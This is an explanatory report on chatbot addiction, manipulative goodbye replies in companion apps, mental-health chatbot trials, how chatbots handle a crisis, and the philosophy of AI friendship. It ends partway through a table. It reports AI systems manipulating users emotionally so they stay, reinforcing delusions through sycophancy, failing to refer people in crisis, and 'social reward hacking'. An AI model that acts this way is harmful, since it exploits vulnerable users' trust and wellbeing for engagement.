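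Shen (2026) notes that critics doubt whether chatbot addiction is a real condition, because there is too little evidence that it damages people's lives or stops them functioning. She agrees that researchers shouldn't treat everyday habits as illnesses, but warns that real problems could go undiagnosed. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that her team found some people's chatbot use follows addictive patterns and affects their daily lives. The team partly blames the "genie-like" way chatbots easily grant almost any request.

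The critics have a good case against the word "addiction", which implies a recognisable disorder with a known course. But a student who misses school after talking to a character all night still has a problem. There is enough evidence to say that some people have such problems, but not to say how many, or whether the chatbot caused them.

### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Some features of companion apps seem likely to make stopping harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at what happens when users say goodbye. In three sets of chat records, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, rising to more than half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

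The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or demanded an answer. Others hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or acted out physically holding the user back.

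PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

These figures don't show that the companies wrote such replies on purpose. On several of the apps, people talk to invented characters, and a jealous character may beg someone to stay because that suits the part. A model can also learn such replies from its training text, or from tuning that rewards longer conversations. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to show that their business models cause the replies.

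De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye to it and receive a randomly assigned reply. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
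| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper describes the largest increase in engagement as 14-fold, but that figure is high mainly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent hardly any more messages. The reply that kept people longest added less than a minute and a half.

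People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Curiosity kept them talking when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger led them to write more after every type of manipulative reply. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied. In three-quarters of these, people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One person, after the chatbot acted out grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

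Guilt had no detectable effect, but these people had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in the same character every night for a year might find a plea not to leave much harder to ignore. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't say whether such replies lead to dependence. In a last experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

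Recognizing manipulation seems to help people resist it. According to a summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), people who thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

### Warning signs

Nobody has yet shown that any particular sign predicts later harm from a chatbot. The signs below come mostly from users' own accounts and donated conversations, so they are reasons to look more closely at a habit, but not enough to diagnose a problem. The most convincing ones involve a loss of control or harm to the rest of a person's life.

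- **Trying to cut down and failing.** Teenagers describe this in their posts, and it is a better sign than long hours because the person has already decided that the use is too much.
- **Lost sleep, neglected work or damaged relationships.** These are harms in themselves, whether the chatbot caused them or gave someone a way to avoid dealing with them.
- **Serious distress when the chatbot is unavailable or changes.** Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Brief disappointment is ordinary.
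- **Dropping people in favour of the chatbot.** Turning down invitations or no longer confiding in friends is more telling than having few friends, which may have been the reason for using a chatbot in the first place.
- **Letting the chatbot settle personal decisions.** One user told a chatbot that she would hold it responsible if her relationship ended badly.
- **Feeling that the chatbot needs looking after.** Guilt about leaving it alone can keep someone talking when they would rather stop.

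A chatbot company could see some of these signs, such as repeated attempts to leave, but only by monitoring very private conversations. It would usually miss others. A woman who has stopped answering her friends' messages may never mention it to the chatbot, and her friends are more likely to notice.

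## Is it safe to turn to a chatbot in distress?

Someone in distress might open a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, a companion app such as Replika, or a tool built for mental health. Trials suggest that the mental health tools can ease mild or moderate symptoms over a few weeks. General chatbots handle a crisis much better than they did in 2024, but they still often fail to direct people to help. There is little comparable evidence on companion apps, and several of them try to stop people leaving a conversation, which makes them less suitable in a crisis.

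### Tools built for mental health

Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing a chatbot called Therabot in 2019, with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 106 adults to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

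Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in users at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than people on a waiting list.

These percentages measure change from people's own starting scores, so they include regression to the mean and any other improvement that would have happened without the app. If depression in the waiting-list group had fallen by 20%, for example, only 31 points of the 51% drop among Therabot users could be attributed to the app.

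A waiting list lets researchers subtract that natural improvement, but it can't show what helped. People with the app also got daily prompts, attention and a reason to expect to feel better, while those on the list knew they were getting nothing yet. The Dartmouth researchers say the results are comparable to those of outpatient therapy, but that comparison relies on other studies because they didn't randomly assign anyone to see a therapist.

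Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, also used a waiting list. They tested Flourish, the wellbeing app that didn't reply manipulatively when users said goodbye, for six weeks with 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot asks about the user's mood and suggests exercises, some of which involve other people, such as paying someone a compliment.

By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Their loneliness also fell faster, and they did better on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. Most of these results only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes. The app had no detectable effect on depression,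 anxiety, stress or negative feelings. Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker, and De Freitas, who also led the study of goodbyes, advises the company and holds shares in it.

The advantage chatbots show over a waiting list often disappears when the comparison group also gets something to do. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, gave 540 Americans with symptoms of anxiety or depression either an AI therapy app or the same course as a digital workbook. People with the app opened it 2.4 times as often as the others opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their symptoms improved no more. Several of the researchers work for the app's maker, which stood to gain from a better result.

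A chatbot built for therapy may not work better than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 people to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. On one measure of depression, both chatbot groups did better than the group given nothing, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on a second measure of depression, on anxiety or on wellbeing. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two chatbots, and the researchers had told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were a therapist.

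Some results are more favourable. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students had less anxiety after 12 weeks with an AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy.

Pooled results fairly consistently show that chatbots reduce depression, but the results for anxiety are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. In eight studies of anxiety, the effect was close to zero. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of studies of university students, found that chatbots reduced both depression and anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations when the comparison group got little or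 nothing. It found no reliable extra benefit over other conversational programs, though only two comparisons were available.

### The people watching over the trials

While people used Therabot, Heinz and colleagues' staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, for instance when Therabot gave medical advice. If safety concerns arose at the same rate in an app with a million similar users, its staff would have to step in about 140,000 times over the same period.

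No group used Therabot without supervision, so the trial can't show how much of its safety record was due to the staff, though it does show that they had work to do. Heinz himself concluded that no chatbot of this kind was ready to work in mental health without human oversight. Flourish also had human oversight. Its software scanned conversations for signs of risk, displayed crisis contacts and flagged some conversations for trained staff supervised by a clinical psychologist.

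Users of a general chatbot can't count on similar supervision. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Evidence that a supervised app is safe therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe, even if ChatGPT's replies are just as good.

### How many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT?

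OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of serious distress. The percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and more than a billion in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column of the table assumes that the 2025 percentages still hold.

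| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with false beliefs or hearing voices that others don't. Mania is a state of extreme energy and confidence, usually with little sleep. Some people are counted in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total.

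The estimates are uncertain because they come from software that looks for rare events. Suppose that 0.10% of users really were planning suicide, and that the software caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of them wrongly. Out of a billion users, it would also miss 200,000 who were planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

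The figures also don't count people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Any large population includes many people in distress, and some will mention it to whatever chatbot they use. To judge the harm, outsiders would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI says an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after.

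### How general chatbots respond in a crisis

Researchers can't ethically leave people in danger alone with a chatbot to see what happens, so most tests use simulated users. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published one of the largest in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024. Other models scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

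Older models such as GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, depending on the model. Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide, and these models more often helped people reach human support. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* adds that Chinese models did worse overall.

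The remaining failures mostly occurred when a user presented the situation as a task. A model that would respond carefully to someone who said he wanted to die might still help him write a farewell letter or a story plainly about himself. It is hard to decide which requests of this kind to refuse, since novelists write about suicide and dying people write farewell letters.

These are simulations, and Transluce could access the older models only through the developer interface, not the apps that most people used. For current models, Transluce found that the consumer apps show banners with crisis contacts but are not otherwise generally safer than the developer versions.

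A chatbot can avoid harmful replies and still fail to refer a person in distress to help. Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that, in tests by the company Scale AI, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised distress but didn't refer the user to a resource such as a crisis line in about 35% of conversations. (The headline is wrong because the 35% is a share of conversations, not chatbots.) The problem was worst in longer exchanges, where the models offered sympathy instead of a referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) also reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently didn't refer people to help.

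Chatbots are less likely to respond well when the danger is less obvious. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, including 300 role plays about suicide designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. In a separate test on eating disorders, they missed important clues, which can look like ordinary talk about dieting, discipline or fitness.

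OpenAI's own results depend heavily on who scores the replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis or mania, its automated test rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies as satisfactory, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesirable replies. The two results don't contradict each other, because they used different older models for comparison, but the clinicians' finding is a more cautious guide to the size of the improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

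Companies have added features that bring in another person, but these help only if people can find them and they work. ChatGPT lets users name someone they trust for support in a crisis, but *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) warns that someone already in crisis may struggle to set it up. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's alerts to the parents of suicidal teenagers had failed. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk.

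### How a long conversation goes wrong

Suppose a man who has hardly slept for a week tells a chatbot that the number plates in his street contain messages for him. The chatbot asks which messages he has found. This question implies that the messages are real, even though it sounds neutral.

He lists six plates, and the chatbot adds to his belief by pointing out that three of them contain digits from his date of birth. He asks it to keep a record, and by the next evening the conversation contains pages of dates, plates and interpretations, nearly all of which treat the messages as real.

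A language model continues the text so far, and another interpretation of the plates now fits that text better than a sudden statement that they mean nothing. This makes the model less likely to challenge him. Sycophancy has the same effect. If the chatbot has a memory, it may carry notes about the plates into a new conversation.

The chat history also gives the man what looks like a second opinion, although the chatbot's only information about his situation came from him. When his wife says that the plates are just plates, he can show her forty pages of chat as evidence.

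In a long conversation, even a chatbot that usually responds well has many chances to make a first mistake. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of treating a user's delusion as true, the chance of at least one such reply in 200 would be 87%. In practice the replies aren't independent, because accepting the delusion once makes the chatbot more likely to accept it again. OpenAI describes long conversations as particularly challenging, and estimates that its updated models remained more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult ones.

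A good reply to someone with a delusion challenges the belief without dismissing the fear it causes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges that he is frightened, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, helps him calm down and suggests that he talk to a doctor or someone he trusts.

### What is known about reinforced delusions

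The tests show that chatbots can reinforce delusions and that older models did so often. Clinicians have also described patients whose false beliefs grew over days or weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and some people have given researchers their transcripts. These records show what the chatbot wrote, but not how the person would have done without it.

Press reports often call such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. Many have at least two possible explanations, and both can be true of the same person. The chatbot may have turned a passing suspicion into a fixed belief, or the person may already have been falling ill and talked to it all night because mania kept them awake.

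Coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Suppose 2 people in 10,000 develop psychosis each year. Among a billion users, that would be 200,000 people, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have had long, strange conversations with a chatbot that journalists could report. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would have to follow large groups of users and similar non-users over time. Until then, it is reasonable to treat the risk as real for people who have had psychosis or mania before, because reinforcing a delusion is harmful whether or not the chatbot started it.

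### Deaths and lawsuits

Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later died by suicide to harm themselves. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son towards taking his own life. Both companies deny the claims, Jordan News reports.

A legal complaint sets out one side's case, usually with the most damaging messages. Full transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently, or that the company should have foreseen the danger. A court may have to decide both questions, and they may go unanswered if the company settles. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states have subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that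 the states have found wrongdoing.

A chatbot might also contribute to a death without encouraging it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Having somewhere private to talk may have made it easier for her to hide how ill she was, but without it she might have told nobody.

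### When the alternative is no help

The best argument for turning to a chatbot is that many people have nobody else to turn to. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Waits for mental health services average more than three months. Almost three-quarters of the people who used Therabot were getting no other treatment.

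For these people, the comparison with a waiting list is the right one, because it can show that having the app for the next two months is better than having nothing. It can't show that a chatbot is better than a workbook or a therapist. A workbook may do as much good and carries less risk of a harmful reply, though people are less likely to open it.

Chatbots are also available when other help isn't. People used Therabot more at times such as the middle of the night. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that people valued chatbots because they were always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and because using them didn't burden a friend.

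People often overestimate how much others will judge them for seeking help, but the fear still keeps them from seeking it. In an American student survey that Cachia and colleagues cite, 41% of students believed others would judge them for seeking help, while only 7% said they would judge a fellow student. Someone who confides in a chatbot doesn't have to find out whether other people would judge her. This is useful if it helps her say a painful thing for the first time, but less useful if she never tells anyone else.

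### What to bring to a chatbot, and what to bring to a person

The evidence for using a chatbot is strongest for mild or moderate low mood and weaker for worry. A purpose-built tool with trained staff behind it is safer. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* says chatbots may also suit people who want to learn about a condition or practise a CBT exercise. It also notes that most trials cover mild to moderate symptoms and often exclude people at high risk. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others.

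No trial described here shows that a chatbot can keep someone safe in an emergency. The following call for a person at once:

- thoughts of suicide or self-harm, especially with a plan or an intention to act;
- hearing voices, or becoming convinced of things that people close by find impossible;
- several days of very little sleep with unusual energy or confidence;
- fainting, chest pain or confusion in someone who is eating very little;
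- danger from another person, or a fear of hurting someone.

In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. People elsewhere can contact their local emergency number or a national crisis line. Anyone who suspects an eating disorder should see a doctor, even if it isn't an emergency, because chatbots tend to miss the signs.

Some people can type to a chatbot what they can't say aloud. They can send what they wrote to a friend or a doctor, or ask the chatbot to help write a two-line message asking someone to call.

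## Can a chatbot be a friend?

Many people who talk to a chatbot for company call it a friend, and some mean it literally. Most traditional accounts of friendship imply that those who mean it literally are mistaken, because friends care about each other for the other's sake, and there is no good evidence that a chatbot cares about anyone. Some philosophers reply that a chatbot can come close enough to being a friend, or that something less than a full friend can still be worth having. Either way, anyone who trusts an AI companion is also trusting the company that runs it.

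### What friendship requires

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that friends wish each other well and that each knows the other does. Wishing a stranger well counts only as goodwill. He distinguished friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and good character, and valued the last kind most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, philosophers since then have mostly agreed that friendship involves mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity, though they disagree on what each means.

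Chatbots do many things that look like goodwill. If a user mentions a job interview on Thursday, a chatbot with memory may wish her luck and ask on Friday how it went. These messages are weak evidence that the chatbot has feelings or wants her to get the job, because chatbots learn from text by people who wished one another luck and would produce such messages whether or not they felt anything. Nobody has a reliable test for experience in a machine.

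Chatbots do better on shared activity. A user and a chatbot can plan a garden, play a word game or argue about a film. But the chatbot can't help the user move house, and if it says it spent the morning baking, it has made that up.

The philosophers Cocking and Kennett, who proposed an influential account of friendship in 1998, think close friends also shape each other. In *Intimate Relations*, Baltzly and Kennett describe two ways this happens. Friends direct each other, as when someone goes bowling or tries to acquire a taste for red wine only because a friend likes it. They also interpret each other, as when someone comes to see herself as funny because her friend laughs at her jokes.

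A chatbot can shape a user in both ways. It can get her interested in opera, or tell her that she is more stubborn than she thinks. But in a friendship the shaping has to be mutual. Baltzly and Kennett say that therapy isn't friendship partly because only the patient is open to being shaped, and partly because the relationship has a set goal and ends when the patient is well. Talking to a companion chatbot has no set goal, so it is closer to friendship in that respect. The chatbot also adapts to the user, but it would adapt as readily to anybody. A friend who takes up bowling for someone's sake, by contrast, gives up an evening she could have spent on something else.

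A chatbot's readiness to agree also makes it a poor interpreter of its user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people normally trust a friend to step in when she sees them harming themselves. A sycophantic chatbot may not do this, and even a frank one knows little beyond what the user has told it.

### Can a person be a friend to a chatbot?

Most of the debate is about whether a chatbot can care about its user. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, ask instead whether the user can care about the chatbot. Their argument runs as follows:

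1. To be someone's friend is to care about that person's good for its own sake.
2. This makes sense only if the other party has a good of its own.
3. A chatbot is a tool, so what counts as good for it depends on what people want from it.
4. Nobody who understands what a chatbot is can therefore be a friend to one.

They compare a car with a camel. Both have parts that can work well or badly, and sand in the fuel line is bad for a car much as cyanide is bad for a camel. But a car is in good condition when it does what people built it to do, while a camel's health matters to the camel's own life, even if nobody rides it. A collector may love a car for its beauty or history, but it would be very odd to maintain it for the car's own sake. Aristotle similarly calls it absurd, in the Standard Ebooks translation, to wish wine well, since at most we want it to keep so that we can drink it.

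Lott and Hasselberger argue that a chatbot's character is a tool, like the software that runs it, because its makers designed its personality to serve a purpose. This is their reply to the objection that users love the character, not the software. They imagine a chatbot called Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding. If a virus made the character cheerful, the character would be better off but the product would be broken.

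The third step is the weakest. The purpose something was made for doesn't settle whether it has a good of its own, since people breed guard dogs for a purpose and the dogs can still suffer. Lott and Hasselberger reply that a dog is a living thing whose body works to keep it alive. But if a machine could suffer, things could go badly for it whatever its makers wanted, and it would make sense to care about it for its own sake. Their argument is about current systems, and it is convincing if those systems can't suffer or have interests of their own.

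### The case for robot friendship

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, has defended friendship with robots in an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He starts from a demanding version of Aristotle's highest form of friendship, which requires friends to share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals and spend time together in varied settings. Critics say that a robot can't meet all of these conditions, mainly because it has no inner life.

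Danaher replies that nobody has access to a human friend's inner life either, and that we can judge whether a friend cares about us only by what she says and does over time. He argues that it would be arbitrary to demand more of a robot that behaved just as consistently. When he wrote the essay, he thought robots' performances weren't yet good enough.

Chatbots have since become far better at conversation. But people judge friends largely by whether they will make sacrifices, such as giving up a Saturday or risking a quarrel by saying something unwelcome. A chatbot gives up nothing by answering at three in the morning, so current chatbots still fall short by Danaher's own test, even though their conversation alone would often pass.

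His other argument doesn't depend on that test. Most human friendships also fall short of Aristotle's ideal, and people still value them. Someone can enjoy playing tennis with a regular partner even if the partner is lying about his job and family. Danaher thinks people can have useful or pleasant friendships of this kind with robots, even if the affection goes only one way. Soldiers in Iraq held a funeral with a 21-gun salute for Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot that couldn't talk.

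Danaher also thinks robots could improve friendships between people. An old man who depends on his daughter for everything may find it hard to be her equal. If a machine took over some of the care, they might have more time to enjoy each other's company.

The word "friend" may still be too generous for the lesser kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a friendship based on pleasure seems to involve some concern for the other person, and without it there may be only a pleasant arrangement. Danaher could accept this and still say that the arrangement is worth having. Whether it is depends on its effects, and some of the evidence is discouraging. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French trial of 12,365 adults. People assigned to four weeks of personal conversations with chatbots enjoyed them but ended up lonelier than people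 who carried on as usual.

In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) argue that friendship, whether with a person or an AI, requires only that both parties have positive intentions towards each other and that their interactions are mostly rewarding. They treat feelings as just a sign of this. An emotional person may feel more joy at a friend's success than a reserved or depressed one, without being the better friend. That is a good argument against measuring friendship by strength of feeling, but it doesn't show that someone could be a friend while feeling nothing at all.

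### Replies to Danaher

Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, argues that behaviour is not our only evidence of feelings. Each of us knows we have feelings, and other people are built much as we are, so their kind words probably have feelings behind them. With a chatbot, we know roughly how the words are produced. Similarly, someone watching a play doesn't believe the actor is in love, however good the performance, because she knows he is acting. Prvulovich also objects that Weijers and Munn's conditions would count a kind nurse or teacher as a friend.

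The reply succeeds against Danaher's argument. Knowing that a model predicts text makes its kind words much weaker evidence of caring than the same words from a person, though it doesn't by itself tell us whether the model has any experiences.

Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, makes a different objection. Danaher and others compare friendship to playing a part, since friends also tell white lies and pretend to listen. Coggins argues that people become friends by no longer playing a part. She imagines a gay man who lets his colleagues assume he is straight, then takes the risk of telling one of them the truth because he trusts her. A chatbot has had no life to tell anyone about, so anything it confides is fiction.

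A chatbot can truthfully say which company made it and roughly when its training ended, but this is more like reading out a label than confiding in someone. Coggins may go too far in treating confiding as necessary for every friendship. Some old friends mostly talk about football, but they still know a good deal about each other's lives, most of it true.

### Deception and the instinct to look after things

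Coggins also describes Robert and Linda Sparrow's 2006 argument that it is wrong to let people in aged care believe a robot cares about them, because doing so means taking part in a lie. Danaher doubts that a robot deceives anyone if it always acts as if it cares. But when a companion chatbot tells a user it missed her all day, it makes a factual claim that its makers have no good reason to think is true.

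How serious this is depends on what the user believes. Hornsby says people who believe a robot is their friend are deluded, while people who know it isn't and enjoy pretending are playing an imaginative game. Elder (2016) recommends robots whose design is unlikely to fool people, such as Paro, a robot seal for elderly patients. Few patients have met a real seal, so they are less likely to mistake Paro for one than to mistake a realistic robot baby for a real baby. In this respect, a chatbot that writes like a person is more like the robot baby than like Paro.

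People can also respond to a chatbot as if it were a person while knowing that it isn't. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with the program, she asked him to leave the room.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) attributes such responses to two instincts. Attachment leads people to seek comfort when distressed, and caregiving leads them to comfort someone who seems distressed. Companions appeal to attachment by being always available, attentive and uncritical. They appeal to caregiving by expressing needs of their own, as when an app responds to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help.

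In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. So strong attachment may depend on how a company designs and presents the product, though people who want a close companion are also more likely to choose Replika.

Acting on these instincts is not in itself a mistake. They also bind people to babies and pets, and De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can do people good. But nobody has shown that a pleading chatbot needs anything, as a crying baby needs care. This is a problem for Danaher's test, because a company can design a chatbot to act as if it needs people, to keep them talking. De Freitas also suggests that people may give chatbots the care they would otherwise give to other people, but researchers have yet to test this prediction.

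### The company behind the companion

Even if Danaher is right, or chatbots are conscious and fond of their users, a company still decides how the companion behaves, what it costs and whether it continues to exist. Human friends also change, move away and die, but no outside party can rewrite a friend's personality overnight.

Luka, the company behind Replika, had let users pay to call themselves "married" to their chatbot companions. In early 2023, it switched off the companions' erotic role play. Lott and Hasselberger quote one user who said the change was "like losing a best friend". They note that most of the upset users seemed to miss what Replika had given them, and that few worried that the chatbot itself was suffering.

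Something similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from an older model to GPT-5. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts from before and after each change. Both changes led to more negative posts, but Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users and more often wrote that their companion's personality was gone. Users of either product who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health. People who post about such changes are probably more upset than those who don't, so the posts show what the loss can be like but not how common it is.

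In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. People may recover faster than they expect.

A company can have good reasons to change a model. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and keeping it for the sake of users who were attached to it would have been worse. But the more attached people are, the more any change hurts them, including one that makes the chatbot safer. Weijers and Munn suggest that if such friendships are real, a company may have to warn or compensate users before it ends a service. The case for a warning seems just as good if the friendships are not real, because users still grieve when the service ends.

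Users also trust the company with what they say. Coggins points out that companion robots almost always send what they hear to their manufacturers, and a chatbot that runs on a company's computers necessarily does the same. A human friend can keep a secret by saying nothing, but a secret told to a chatbot is already in the company's records, and the user has to rely on the company's promises about them.

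### A chatbot that serves the user over time

In AI research, "alignment" means making AI systems do what they should, such as pursuing their users' goals. This is usually hard even when those goals stay the same. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a person wants and how they judge the chatbot.

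Suppose a shy student tells a chatbot in January that he wants to make friends. By June he says he would rather stay in and talk to the chatbot. A chatbot that follows his latest wishes will keep him company every evening, and he will rate it highly. But if the chatbot helped create that wish, fulfilling it is poor evidence that the chatbot has served him well.

Kirk and colleagues call the general danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well in a way its makers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In the social version, a chatbot uses flattery or emotional closeness to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's wellbeing. Like sycophancy, this can happen without anyone intending it.

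"Socioaffective alignment" is their name for designing a chatbot with this mutual influence in mind. They set out three conflicts within a user's own interests:

- **Now or later.** Doing a task for someone gives immediate relief, but she may be better off learning to do it herself.
- **Influence or self-direction.** A chatbot that knows someone well can help him choose, but the choice should still be his own.
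- **The chatbot or other people.** Easy company can be a comfort, but it may leave someone less practised at compromise and disagreement.

A chatbot might help the student rehearse an invitation, then ask a few days later whether he had sent it. It could still talk to him on evenings when nobody was free.

The proposal is an untested framework, and it could easily become paternalistic, because some people, after careful thought, prefer a quiet evening with a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues say that a chatbot should push people to change only if they seek change, and admit that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. One partial safeguard would be to ask users early on what they want from the chatbot and remind them of their answer later. The student could still say that he had changed his mind, but the reminder would make him notice the change.

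### Tool, character, confidant or friend

People can treat the same chatbot in very different ways, and each way makes different expectations reasonable.

| The user treats it as | Reasonable to expect | Reasonable to tell it | Reasonable to rely on it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Useful work with some mistakes | What the task requires | Work that the user can check, or where a mistake would matter little |
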